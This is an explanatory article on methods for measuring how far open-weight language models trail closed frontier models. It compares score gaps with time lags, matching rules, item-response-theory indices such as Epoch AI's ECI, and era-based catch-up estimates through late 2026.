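# Methods for measuring how far open-weight models lag the closed frontier

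## What does "months behind" mean?

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text. Its abilities depend on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training it on data. Open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, have published weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter them. Developers of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, keep the weights private and let customers use the models only through an app or a programming interface (API).

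The best open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones, and observers tend to state the gap in months. The gap matters partly because it gives governments and AI companies time to study a new ability before anyone can download it, according to researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, quoted in TIME. Published estimates differ, even when they come from the same organisation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of four months in May 2026 on a broad index of ability, about seven in September on a test with photographs of furniture assembly, and six to seven in October on cyber skill. Some of that variation is probably real, since a model can be further behind at one skill than at another, but some comes from how people define and count the months.

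People also use the word "open" in different ways. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) reserves "fully open" for models under a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves, and uses "open weight" for models with some restrictions on use, such as Meta's Llama. For measuring a lag, a model counts as open if the public can download its weights, and the licence matters little. Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore counts, although a company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

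Testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An index combines several benchmark scores into one number.

Contamination means that a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers. A contaminated model may recall an answer it could not have worked out, so its score overstates its ability. Benchmark-targeting means training or tuning a model for the kind of task in a known benchmark, without necessarily using its questions. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can do this by building practice environments that closely mimic the benchmark's tasks. Either practice distorts a comparison between open-weight and closed models to the extent that it raises one side's scores more than the other's.

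### Two distances on one graph

The closed frontier, C(t), is the highest score of any closed model released by date t. On a graph of scores against release dates, it is a staircase that steps up on the day a closed model beats the previous best closed score. The open frontier, O(t), is the same measure for open-weight models.

The score gap is the vertical distance between the two staircases on one date:

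G(t) = C(t) − O(t)

The time lag is the horizontal distance. Start at the open frontier today and go left, at the same height, to the day on which the closed frontier first got there:

L(t) = t − T, where T is the earliest date on which C(T) ≥ O(t)

If the best open-weight model beats every closed one, no such date exists, and the lag counts as zero or as an open-weight lead. An invented example with five models illustrates the two quantities.

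| Release date | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 January | Closed-1 | 50 |
| 1 April | Closed-2 | 60 |
| 1 July | Open-1 | 57 |
| 1 September | Closed-3 | 70 |
| 1 December | Open-2 | 66 |

On 1 July the best open-weight score is 57. Closed-2 was the first closed model to reach 57 or more, on 1 April, so the time lag is three months. The score gap is 60 − 57 = 3 points. The same subtraction on later dates gives:

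| Date | Best closed score | Best open score | Score gap | Time lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 July | 60 | 57 | 3 | 3 months |
| 1 October | 70 | 57 | 13 | 6 months |
| 30 November | 70 | 57 | 13 | 8 months |
| 1 December | 70 | 66 | 4 | 3 months |

The score gap changes only when somebody releases a better model. The time lag grows by a day every day and drops when a better open-weight model comes out, so its plot has a sawtooth shape. The release of Closed-3 on 1 September adds ten points to the score gap but doesn't change the time lag, because the date when closed models first reached 57 stays the same.

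A lag measured on a release day is therefore the low point of the sawtooth. Both open-weight models in the example were three months behind when they came out, but the average lag over every day from July to the end of November is about five and a half months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures on release days and finds lags between 2.2 and 9.8 months for the 23 open-weight models that beat all earlier ones. Epoch AI averages the daily lag instead, and its estimate for January to May 2026 is four months.

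### Raschka's chart of 3 December 2026

Sebastian Raschka, who writes books and courses on language models, gives both kinds of figure for the same model in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). His scores come from the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models released years apart on one scale using item response theory (a statistical model that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together). For each major open-weight release since May 2024, he counts back from the day the weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded its score.

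Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model at its level. Raschka's chart of 3 December puts Kimi 93 days behind. The lag grew by 29 days only because 29 days had passed. Kimi's score was still 337, it still led the open-weight models, and a closed model had still first reached 337 on 1 September. The count will keep rising until an open-weight model with a higher score arrives.

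Anthropic had meanwhile released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Its score of 368 brought the score gap to 31 points but did not change the time lag.

The right figure depends on the question. Moonshot was 64 days behind when it published, while the ability that a person could download on 3 December was 93 days old. For the other releases that Raschka singles out, the lags on release day range from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Amazon Ergo, with DeepSeek-R1 at 130. All of these lags would be longer on an average day.

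A time lag can also be short while the score gap is wide. In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind, according to yaroslavvb's data. It scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.4, but the best closed model already scored 60.

A gap in points means little outside its own scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Fable 5.2 by 31 points on the Progress Index, or 8% of the leader's score. On the Intelligence Index, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives them scores of 47 and 65, a gap of 18 points, or 28%. A month, by contrast, is the same unit on every benchmark. To make points easier to interpret, Epoch AI compares its average score gap of 8 points in early 2026 to the similar gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

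### What counts as matching, and from which day

Two models seldom have exactly the same score, so every estimate of a time lag needs a matching rule. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, lists the options: take the next frontier model above the trailing model's score, take the next one below it, or fit smooth lines through both sets of scores and measure the time between the lines. In the invented example, Open-1 scored 57 on 1 July. The closed model just above it was three months old, and the one just below it was six months old. A straight line between those two closed scores passes 57 in early March, which gives a lag of just under four months. Raschka and yaroslavvb use the model above, which gives the shortest lag, while scaling01 prefers the fitted lines.

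The lag also depends on how measurement error is handled. Suppose scores are uncertain by five points, and an open-weight model counts as level with any closed model that is not clearly better. On 1 July, Open-1 at 57 is then level with Closed-2 at 60, which is still the best closed model, so the lag is zero. On 1 October the lag is one month instead of six, because it is counted only from the date Closed-3 pulls clearly ahead. Epoch AI's figure of four months uses a similar rule, with a statistical test instead of the five-point margin. If Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than that of the closed model it is catching, the average lag would rise to six months on the same data. The score gap needs no such rule because it is the difference between two scores on each date.

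Many models have more than one release date. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later. Counting from first API access reduces Raschka's figure from 64 days to 52. Moonshot also announced its previous model, Kimi K3, in mid-July 2026 before releasing the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The weights date seems better for most purposes, because until then the public can use the model only as a closed one. The earlier date is arguably better for comparing developers' skill.

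However, that comparison would have to treat closed models the same way, and closed developers often hold a finished model for months before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they estimate a wait of about 114 days for Anthropic's Fable 5, assuming its training ended in mid-February 2026. Raschka and Epoch AI count only released models, and both warn that the labs may have had better ones in private. The lag between the best models, released or not, could therefore be longer than any published figure, but nobody outside the companies has the scores to calculate it.

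Some models fall between released and unreleased. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass a verification programme. According to TecAdmin, it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Whether Mythos 5.2 counts as released hardly matters on a general index, but it might matter a good deal on a test of hacking skill.

### Open against closed, China against the United States

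Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and most of the leading closed ones are American, so the gap between open and closed models is easily confused with the gap between China and the US. A Tom's Hardware article opens with Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind. A few paragraphs later, it gives the same figure as the gap between "Eastern and Western" AI, which it predicts will grow to nine months.

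Chinese models and open-weight models overlap only in part. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which came out in November 2026, is Chinese and closed. Amazon Ergo and OpenAI's gpt-oss models are American and open-weight, and Mistral, which also releases weights, is French. The measured lag depends substantially on which groups are compared. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Over much the same period (January 2023 to October 2025), it found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months. Part of the reason for the difference is probably that Meta's Llama models, which are American, were among the strongest open-weight models in 2023 and 2024, so China's slow start lengthened only the average lag between Chinese and American models.

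By late 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model had overtaken the best American one. Raschka puts the Chinese model 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December and the American one, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind.

### Looking back and looking forward

The time lag L(t) is backward-looking. It is the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model equals. People making plans usually want the forward-looking lag, which is how long it will take for an open-weight model to equal today's best closed one. For a closed model released on date R, the forward-looking lag is U − R, where U is the first date on which an open-weight model reaches the closed model's score.

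In the invented example, Open-1 overtook Closed-1 after six months, and Open-2 overtook Closed-2 after eight. On 1 December, Closed-3 is three months old and its score of 70 is still ahead of Open-2's 66. Its forward-looking lag is therefore more than three months, but how much more is not yet known. Similarly, no open model had overtaken Claude Fable 5.2 by 3 December, 24 days after its release.

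Averaging only the gaps that have already closed gives too low a figure. Suppose closed models reach ten new scores on 1 January, and open-weight models match five of them after four months and the other five after twelve. The true average is eight months. An analyst who looks on 1 July sees five closed gaps of four months each and reports an average of four. Counting the five unfinished gaps at their current length of six months raises the average to five, which is still too low because six months is only a lower bound for each of them.

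The error is largest for the newest closed models, because only the shortest gaps have had time to close. A plot of finished gaps against the closed models' release dates will therefore tend to slope downwards at the right-hand end, even if open-weight models are not catching up any faster. Dating each gap by the open-weight model that closed it removes this bias, because every gap that closes on a given day is known that day, but it also changes the question to the backward-looking one.

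Answering the forward-looking question today requires extrapolation. In June 2026, Jamie Dborin, the founder of the AI company Doubleword, drew a straight line through the shrinking backward-looking lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it reached zero around 3 December 2026 (*Prediction*, 2026). He did not believe this result, because when he repeated the exercise on 18 measures from the index's publisher, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka used the same publisher's Progress Index and counted a lag of 93 days.

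## How are many benchmarks combined into one lag?

Raschka's figure of 93 days and Epoch AI's figure of four months are each based on an index, so each depends on how that index combines dozens of test results into one score per model. Averaging the percentages is the obvious method, but it can mislead when models have taken different tests. Suppose an open-weight model has taken only an easy test and scored 73%, while a closed model has taken only a hard one and scored 50%. The averages put the open-weight model 23 points ahead, even though it may well be the weaker model.

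Averages can mislead even when every model has taken every test. A test is saturated when all strong models score near 100%, so that it no longer separates them. If half the tests in an average are saturated, an open-weight model that trails by 20 points on the other half trails by only 10 overall. The gap would keep shrinking as more tests became saturated, even if open-weight models weren't catching up. Replacing the old tests with hard new ones makes weaker models hard to separate instead. yaroslavvb warns that models from 2023 score so low on the Intelligence Index's current tests that their ranking is noisy.

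### Putting models and tests on one scale

Educational testers developed item response theory so that they could compare students who had sat different exams. It places test-takers and tests on the same scale, giving each test-taker an ability, C, and each test a difficulty, D. Here the test-takers are AI models, and a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

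A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As its ability rises above the difficulty, its expected score climbs towards 100% along an S-shaped curve. The slope, α, sets how steep the curve is in the middle.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but their slopes differ.

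| Model's ability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more points of ability to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability well, as long as they are close to its difficulty, while WeirdML covers a wider range of abilities, but less precisely. Near the middle of the curves, a difference of ten percentage points in score corresponds to about five points of ability on WeirdML and two on ARC-AGI.

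Running the formula backwards turns a score, p, into a distance between model and test:

C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

If both tests in the example at the start of this section have a slope of 0.1, the open-weight model's 73% puts it 10 points above the easy test's difficulty, and the closed model's 50% puts it level with the hard test's difficulty. These two results alone can't rank the models, because nothing connects the tests.

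A third model that has taken both tests supplies the connection. Say it scored 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. It is then 20 points above the easy test and 10 points below the hard one, so the hard test is 30 points harder. The closed model is therefore 30 points above the easy test, and it leads the open-weight model by 20 points. If the easy test's difficulty is set at 120, the full picture is:

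| Model | Ability | Easy test (difficulty 120) | Hard test (difficulty 150) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight | 130 | 73% | 12% (predicted) |
| Linking model | 140 | 88% | 27% |
| Closed | 150 | 95% (predicted) | 50% |

The choice of 120 is arbitrary. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged.

In real data, the slopes are also unknown and the links disagree. For example, a second model's scores on both tests might imply that the hard one is 25 points harder, not 30. The analyst therefore estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores.

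### From 1,324 scores to an index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The researchers came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the work, and their method became the basis of the ECI. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and collected the other results from outside sources. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, its own tests and independent leaderboards help offset developers' habit of publishing only their best results.

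The researchers dropped any model with three results or fewer, since such models do little to link the benchmarks. That left 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the total if every model had a score on every benchmark.

Standard item response theory uses answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues used each model's overall score on a benchmark instead, because question-level results are often unavailable. This let them include far more benchmarks, but it also means that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

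Their fit estimates 253 numbers, which are an ability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, except for two values that the researchers fixed by hand to set the scale. A program adjusts these numbers to minimise the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The fit doesn't use release dates, developers or training compute, so it doesn't assume that open-weight models are behind.

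Epoch AI rescales these abilities to produce the ECI, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores.

The fit in the founding paper has a root-mean-square error of about ten percentage points per benchmark score. On a test with a slope of 0.1, that equals about four ECI points near the middle of the curve. A single score is therefore weak evidence of a model's ability, and the index depends on averaging out errors over several. When Ho and colleagues left out random sets of benchmarks, 95% of their estimates of the speed of progress fell between about 20% below and 16% above their main figure. They also got a similar fit after replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. These checks support the long-run trend, but a lag is more sensitive to error because it depends on the order of a few models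 with similar scores.

A single ability score also hides differences in what models are good at. Claude models do better than the fit predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Such differences could distort comparisons between open-weight and closed models. For example, an open-weight model that can't read images will have no scores on tests that include them, so the weakness won't lower its ECI. To show how much the choice of benchmarks matters, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates models' abilities from tests in one field, such as mathematics.

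Ho and colleagues also looked for signs of benchmark-targeting by comparing abilities estimated from benchmarks that a major developer had reported in its own publications with those estimated from benchmarks that none had. The first set gave estimates higher by the equivalent of about three ECI points, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences that large. Because the test averages over all models, it can't show whether open-weight models gain more from targeting than closed ones do, which would affect the measured lag.

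The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI now fits it with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible abilities for each model, and reports the average and a 90% interval. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, because scores near the floor or ceiling are weak evidence of its ability.

### The estimate of May 2026

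To estimate the lag, Epoch AI repeated the same calculation for each of the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May 2026:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those released by that day.
2. Compare it with each model that had led the overall frontier up to then.
3. Find the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than the open-weight one.
4. Count the days since that date.

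The average over all 148 days was four months.

Step 3 requires an estimate of how much the scores could have varied by chance, which Epoch AI got by bootstrapping. It drew a new data set at random from the real benchmark scores, with replacement, so some scores appeared more than once and others not at all, and then fitted the index again. It repeated this many times to see how much each model's ECI depended on which benchmark scores were included.

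Epoch AI always compared two models within the same refit, which matters because the whole scale can shift from one refit to the next. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, had an ECI of 151.6 with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5, a closed model from the same month, had 158.2 with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8. The overlap between these intervals doesn't show that the models are equally capable. Epoch AI sets GPT-5's score at 150, yet its interval still ran from 146.4 to 157.6, so much of the width is probably common to all the models and cancels out when two are compared within one refit.

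The matching rule favors open-weight models. An open-weight model counts as level with a closed model if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits, so 50 wins in 1,000 refits are enough.

Kimi K2.6 shows how much the lag can depend on whether a closed model's lead must be significant to count. Its ECI was above that of GPT-5.1 (149.7), released on 13 November 2025, and below that of Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five days later. If only the estimated scores counted, Kimi K2.6 would have been at least five months behind when it was released on 20 April 2026. But Gemini 3 Pro led it by less than two points, and GPT-5.2, released in December, led it by barely more than two. If neither lead was significant and the first significant one belonged to Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3), released on 5 February, the lag would have been about two and a half months.

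Over the whole period, going strictly by the estimated scores gives the six months mentioned earlier, not Epoch AI's headline four.

Under the 5% rule, noisier scores produce a shorter lag, because more closed models count as level. If Epoch AI had more results for each model and the estimated scores stayed the same, its figure would rise from four months towards six. Failing to show that a closed model is better is also weaker evidence than showing that an open-weight model has caught up. The stricter rule is roughly equivalent to a threshold of 50%, which favours neither side. Six months therefore seems the better central estimate from these data, and four months is closer to the shortest plausible lag.

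The score gap, which needs no matching rule, averaged 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would correspond to nearly seven months.

### Did the lag grow after 2025?

Epoch AI earlier estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The notes to that estimate give a more exact figure of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. In May 2026 Epoch AI described the lag as slightly larger than before, but the evidence for growth is weak because the newer estimate of four months is well inside the earlier interval and the two estimates use different kinds of average.

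In October 2025, Epoch AI averaged over scores instead of days. For each ECI level that both frontiers had reached, it measured the time between when the closed frontier reached it and when the open one did. In the invented example with five models, the daily lag averages about five and a half months from July to the end of November, but averaging over scores from 50 to 66, the range that both frontiers cover, gives about four months. Each score level counts once, on the day an open-weight model reaches it, so the time spent waiting for the next open-weight release carries less weight. The change of method alone could explain the rise from three months to four.

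The earlier average also includes lags that varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, and Epoch AI counted it as a match even though its ECI was 125 against GPT-4's 126. But in the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading closed model, which closed the gap for about seven weeks until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

The scores also changed between the two estimates. Each update refits all the models, so a model's ECI can change without new tests of that model. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had an ECI of 139.6 in the October data and 142.2 the following May. OpenAI's o3 rose from 144.2 to 147.3. In October, Epoch AI also scored the same model separately at different levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5 scored 150.0 at medium effort and 148.5 at high effort, although more effort should help. By May, the two settings shared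 a single score. A difference of a point or two of ECI is evidently within the noise, and in a crowded part of the frontier it can change the estimated lag by several weeks.

### Which models are missing?

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its May figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public benchmarks. Closed developers may also keep their best models private.

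Missing open-weight models push the figure the other way. In October 2025, Epoch AI warned that the current gap probably looked too large because two strong open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, didn't have enough results for an ECI. It expected both to beat DeepSeek-R1. gpt-oss-120b later scored 140.8, slightly below DeepSeek-R1's 142.2. But the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which also had no score in October, later got 145.8. So Epoch AI was probably right that its data overstated the gap, even though it was wrong about gpt-oss-120b.

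Others who use the index run into the same delay. The blog post *How far do open weights trail the frontier* rejects the Artificial Analysis index as too crude and uses the ECI to calculate a lag for each leading open-weight model. It leaves out GLM-5.2 because that model didn't have an ECI score yet. The delay matters most for the newest releases, which are usually the ones people ask about. Once a model has a score, anyone can go back and count the model from its release date.

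By late November 2026, Epoch AI had listed no newer estimate of the lag on the general index, only the separate one for cyber skill. The general estimate therefore predates the open-weight models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the closed models Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

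## What happens to the lag when the frontier speeds up?

Epoch AI's score gap of 8 points and its lag of four to six months describe the same models over the same days. The speed of the closed frontier connects the two figures. Suppose the frontier rises at a steady r points a year. Since date T, when closed models first reached today's open-weight level, it has climbed r × (t − T) points, and that climb is the score gap. So:

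G = r × L, which gives L = G / r

Gaining 8 points takes 6.9 months at 14 points a year and 6.4 months at 15. Both are close to Epoch AI's stricter estimate of six months and well above its headline estimate of four months.

The rates are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best ECI score from December 2021 to December 2025 and fits two straight lines that meet at a break. The best fit puts the break at 8 April 2024, with a rate of 8.3 points a year before it (90% interval 6 to 11) and 15.5 after (13 to 18). At the slower rate, the same 8 points would take 11.5 months, or 9 to 16 months across the interval.

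In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to the models that came before them. It found that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the earlier models by 6. At 6 points a year, a gap of 8 points is a lag of 16 months.

Revisions to the index also change the estimated lag. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro the following April, the frontier rose 9.4 points in Epoch AI's May data but 11.7 points in its September data. An 8-point gap equals 7.3 months at the first rate and 5.8 months at the second, so converting points to months is accurate to within about a month at best.

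Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the frontier sped up on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could have missed an acceleration.

### When the rate changes

In the formula, r is the frontier's average rate between T and today, which may differ from its current rate. Suppose open-weight models copy the closed frontier exactly with a six-month delay, and the frontier speeds up from 8 to 16 points a year on 1 January.

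| Date | Score gap | Gap ÷ old rate | Gap ÷ new rate | Actual lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 January | 4 points | 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 1 April | 6 points | 9 months | 4.5 months | 6 months |
| 1 July | 8 points | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |

On 1 April, half of the six-month lag falls in the slow period and half in the fast one, so neither rate gives the right answer. By July the new rate does. The gap in ability has doubled by then, although the lag has stayed at six months.

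If the gap had instead stayed at 8 points, the lag would have fallen from twelve months to six. Open-weight developers would have sped up as much as closed ones without narrowing the gap. A shrinking lag is therefore weak evidence of catching up unless the score gap shrinks too.

A pause at the closed frontier affects the score gap and the time lag differently. Suppose closed developers release nothing better after 1 July, while open-weight models keep following their old path. The score gap shrinks steadily to zero by 1 January. The time lag stays at six months until an open-weight model passes the best closed model, then drops to zero, even though open-weight models have improved no faster than before. Under Epoch AI's 5% rule, it would drop earlier, once the two models were statistically level. If a closed developer then releases a model that is 8 points better, the score gap returns to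 8 points that day, but the time lag starts again from zero.

Something like the first half of this happened after GPT-4. The best ECI score rose only from 126.2 in March 2023 to 126.5 at the end of February 2024. Cloutier and colleagues attribute the slow progress to OpenAI's focus on making models that were cheaper and faster than GPT-4, namely GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4 came out, but at its own release in May 2024 it was only 3 ECI points behind the best closed model.

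### Steps and trend lines

The conversion assumes that the frontier rises smoothly, but it moves in steps. The table below applies three methods to Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. The first converts the score gap into time at 6 points a year for the 2024 models and 14 for the later ones. The second counts back to the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open model. The third counts back to the date when Epoch AI's fitted line reached the open model's score.

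| Open-weight model | Score gap | Converted gap | Lag behind the best released model | Lag behind the trend line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 3.0 | 6.0 months | 13.8 months | 10.8 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 1.0 | 2.1 months | 1.1 months | 5.1 months |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 3.0 | 2.5 months | 1.1 months | 2.2 months |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 7.6 | 6.5 months | 5.0 months | 7.6 months |
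| Kimi K3, July 2026 (API date) | 5.2 | 4.4 months | 4.4 months | 5.1 months |

The trend line usually gives a longer lag than counting back to the next model above an open-weight score. Epoch AI draws the line through the scores of record-setting models on their release days. It keeps rising between releases while the best released score stays the same, so it usually reaches a given score before a released model exceeds it. The 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 came out 53 days apart on average. If their scores all lay on the line, the two methods would differ by about half that interval, or just under a month. For Kimi K3 the difference is 23 days.

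Llama 3.1 405B shows both methods at their worst. Its lag of 1.1 months is measured from the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 0.2 points below Llama, and counting it as a match would more than double the lag, to 71 days. The trend line gives a lag of five months because it reached Llama's score of 129 in mid-February 2024, but no model released by then had scored above 126.2.

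A trend line is still better for comparing periods, because it is less sensitive to the timing of one release. But counting back to a real model makes more sense for measuring how old an ability is by the time people can download it. A trend line can also hide a pause in progress, because it keeps rising until somebody refits it.

### Does the catching-up time halve with each era?

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis think that using a single continuous trend is a mistake. They divide the history of language models into three eras and choose new tests for each, because benchmarks saturate. The tests for the early-scaling era are simple word problems, short programs and multiple-choice questions. Those for the reasoning era are competition mathematics and the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Those for the agentic era, in which models carry out long tasks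 with tools, cover software engineering, web research and office work.

The study sets the best result of each era to 100, scores the other models relative to it and averages the tests with equal weight. Most of the results come from its own tests, which used software and hardware from the time of each open-weight model's release. It then measures how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each era.

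| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that caught up | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo (75.7) | Llama 3.1 405B (86) | About 17 months, if the halving holds |
| Reasoning | o1 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (78) | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 (56.3) | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 (72.4) | 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era. They also describe a cycle in which a closed developer jumps ahead at the start of an era and the others then work out how it was done. The opening gap was 35.8 points in the early-scaling era, when Llama 2 70B scored 39.9, and 12.1 points in the reasoning era, when DeepSeek-R1 first challenged o1. The gaps aren't directly comparable, because each era uses its own tests and its own definition of a score of 100.

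The finding that the lag halved is based on three eras and depends on which model is chosen to start each one. A drop from 8.5 months to 4.8 is close to half, but a drop from 8.5 to 6 is only about 30%. Cloutier and colleagues start the agentic era with Claude Opus 4.5 because most experts do, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests.

The starting date for o1 matters even more. The 8.5-month lag runs from the release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024 to the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, but OpenAI didn't release the full o1 until 17 December. On the Epoch AI scale, the original DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) beats o1-preview (135.8) but not the full o1 (142.7). If the lag is measured against o1-preview, DeepSeek caught up in 4.3 months. If it is measured against the full o1, it runs from December to May, or 5.3 months. Both figures are close to the 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5, so the lag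 probably didn't halve between the last two eras.

The early-scaling figure is also uncertain. On the ECI, Llama 2 70B was level with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo when it was released that July (113.6 against 113.0, with wide error margins), but on the SemiAnalysis tests it scored barely half as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The catching-up time is the initial gap divided by the speed of open-weight progress, so it falls when the whole field speeds up. Even a real halving of that time therefore wouldn't show that open-weight models were getting closer to the frontier. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5, the closed frontier had advanced to 7.6 ECI points above Kimi K2.6.

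Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 beats it on their agentic tests. They prefer it partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

### The forecast for 3 December 2026

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) uses one index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, instead of resetting the tests. The lag on that index had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, so Dborin's straight line reached zero.

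Any line that slopes downwards reaches zero if extended far enough. This one also starts in the year when the frontier sped up, according to Epoch AI's figures. If the gap stayed at 8 ECI points, the frontier's acceleration from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year would by itself cut the lag from 11.5 months to 6.2, and a line through that decline would also eventually reach zero. The Intelligence Index uses a different scale, so the same may not have happened there, but a falling lag alone can't rule out a constant gap.

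Dborin's own check on 18 measures, which gave the flat average of just under five months, suggests another explanation. The lag on the coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags grew moderately. So the headline index probably reflected a real improvement in coding that didn't extend to most other skills.

The flat average also has weaknesses. Four of the 18 measures are indices that probably share tests with the rest, so the 18 are not independent. The list also includes older tests such as MATH-500. Once closed models stop improving on a saturated test, the lag either keeps growing as time passes or drops to zero, as it does in a pause.

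By 3 December, the Intelligence Index had changed. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released on 27 October, added two tests, upgraded three and removed three. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version. On version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind, scoring 46 against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot had not yet published Kimi's weights, and the best models that people could already download scored 32, which was 26 points behind Claude.

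The result still varied by skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model Artificial Analysis had measured. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models on scientific research tasks in a command-line environment, it scored 34%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

The closed frontier advanced again in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 on the index and passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The gap to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 in October, was then 19 points, or 18 using the score of 47 that Tom's Hardware gives for Kimi. Fable reached 65 only at its maximum effort setting. One setting lower, the leading closed models were tied at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which would cut the gap from 19 points to 16.

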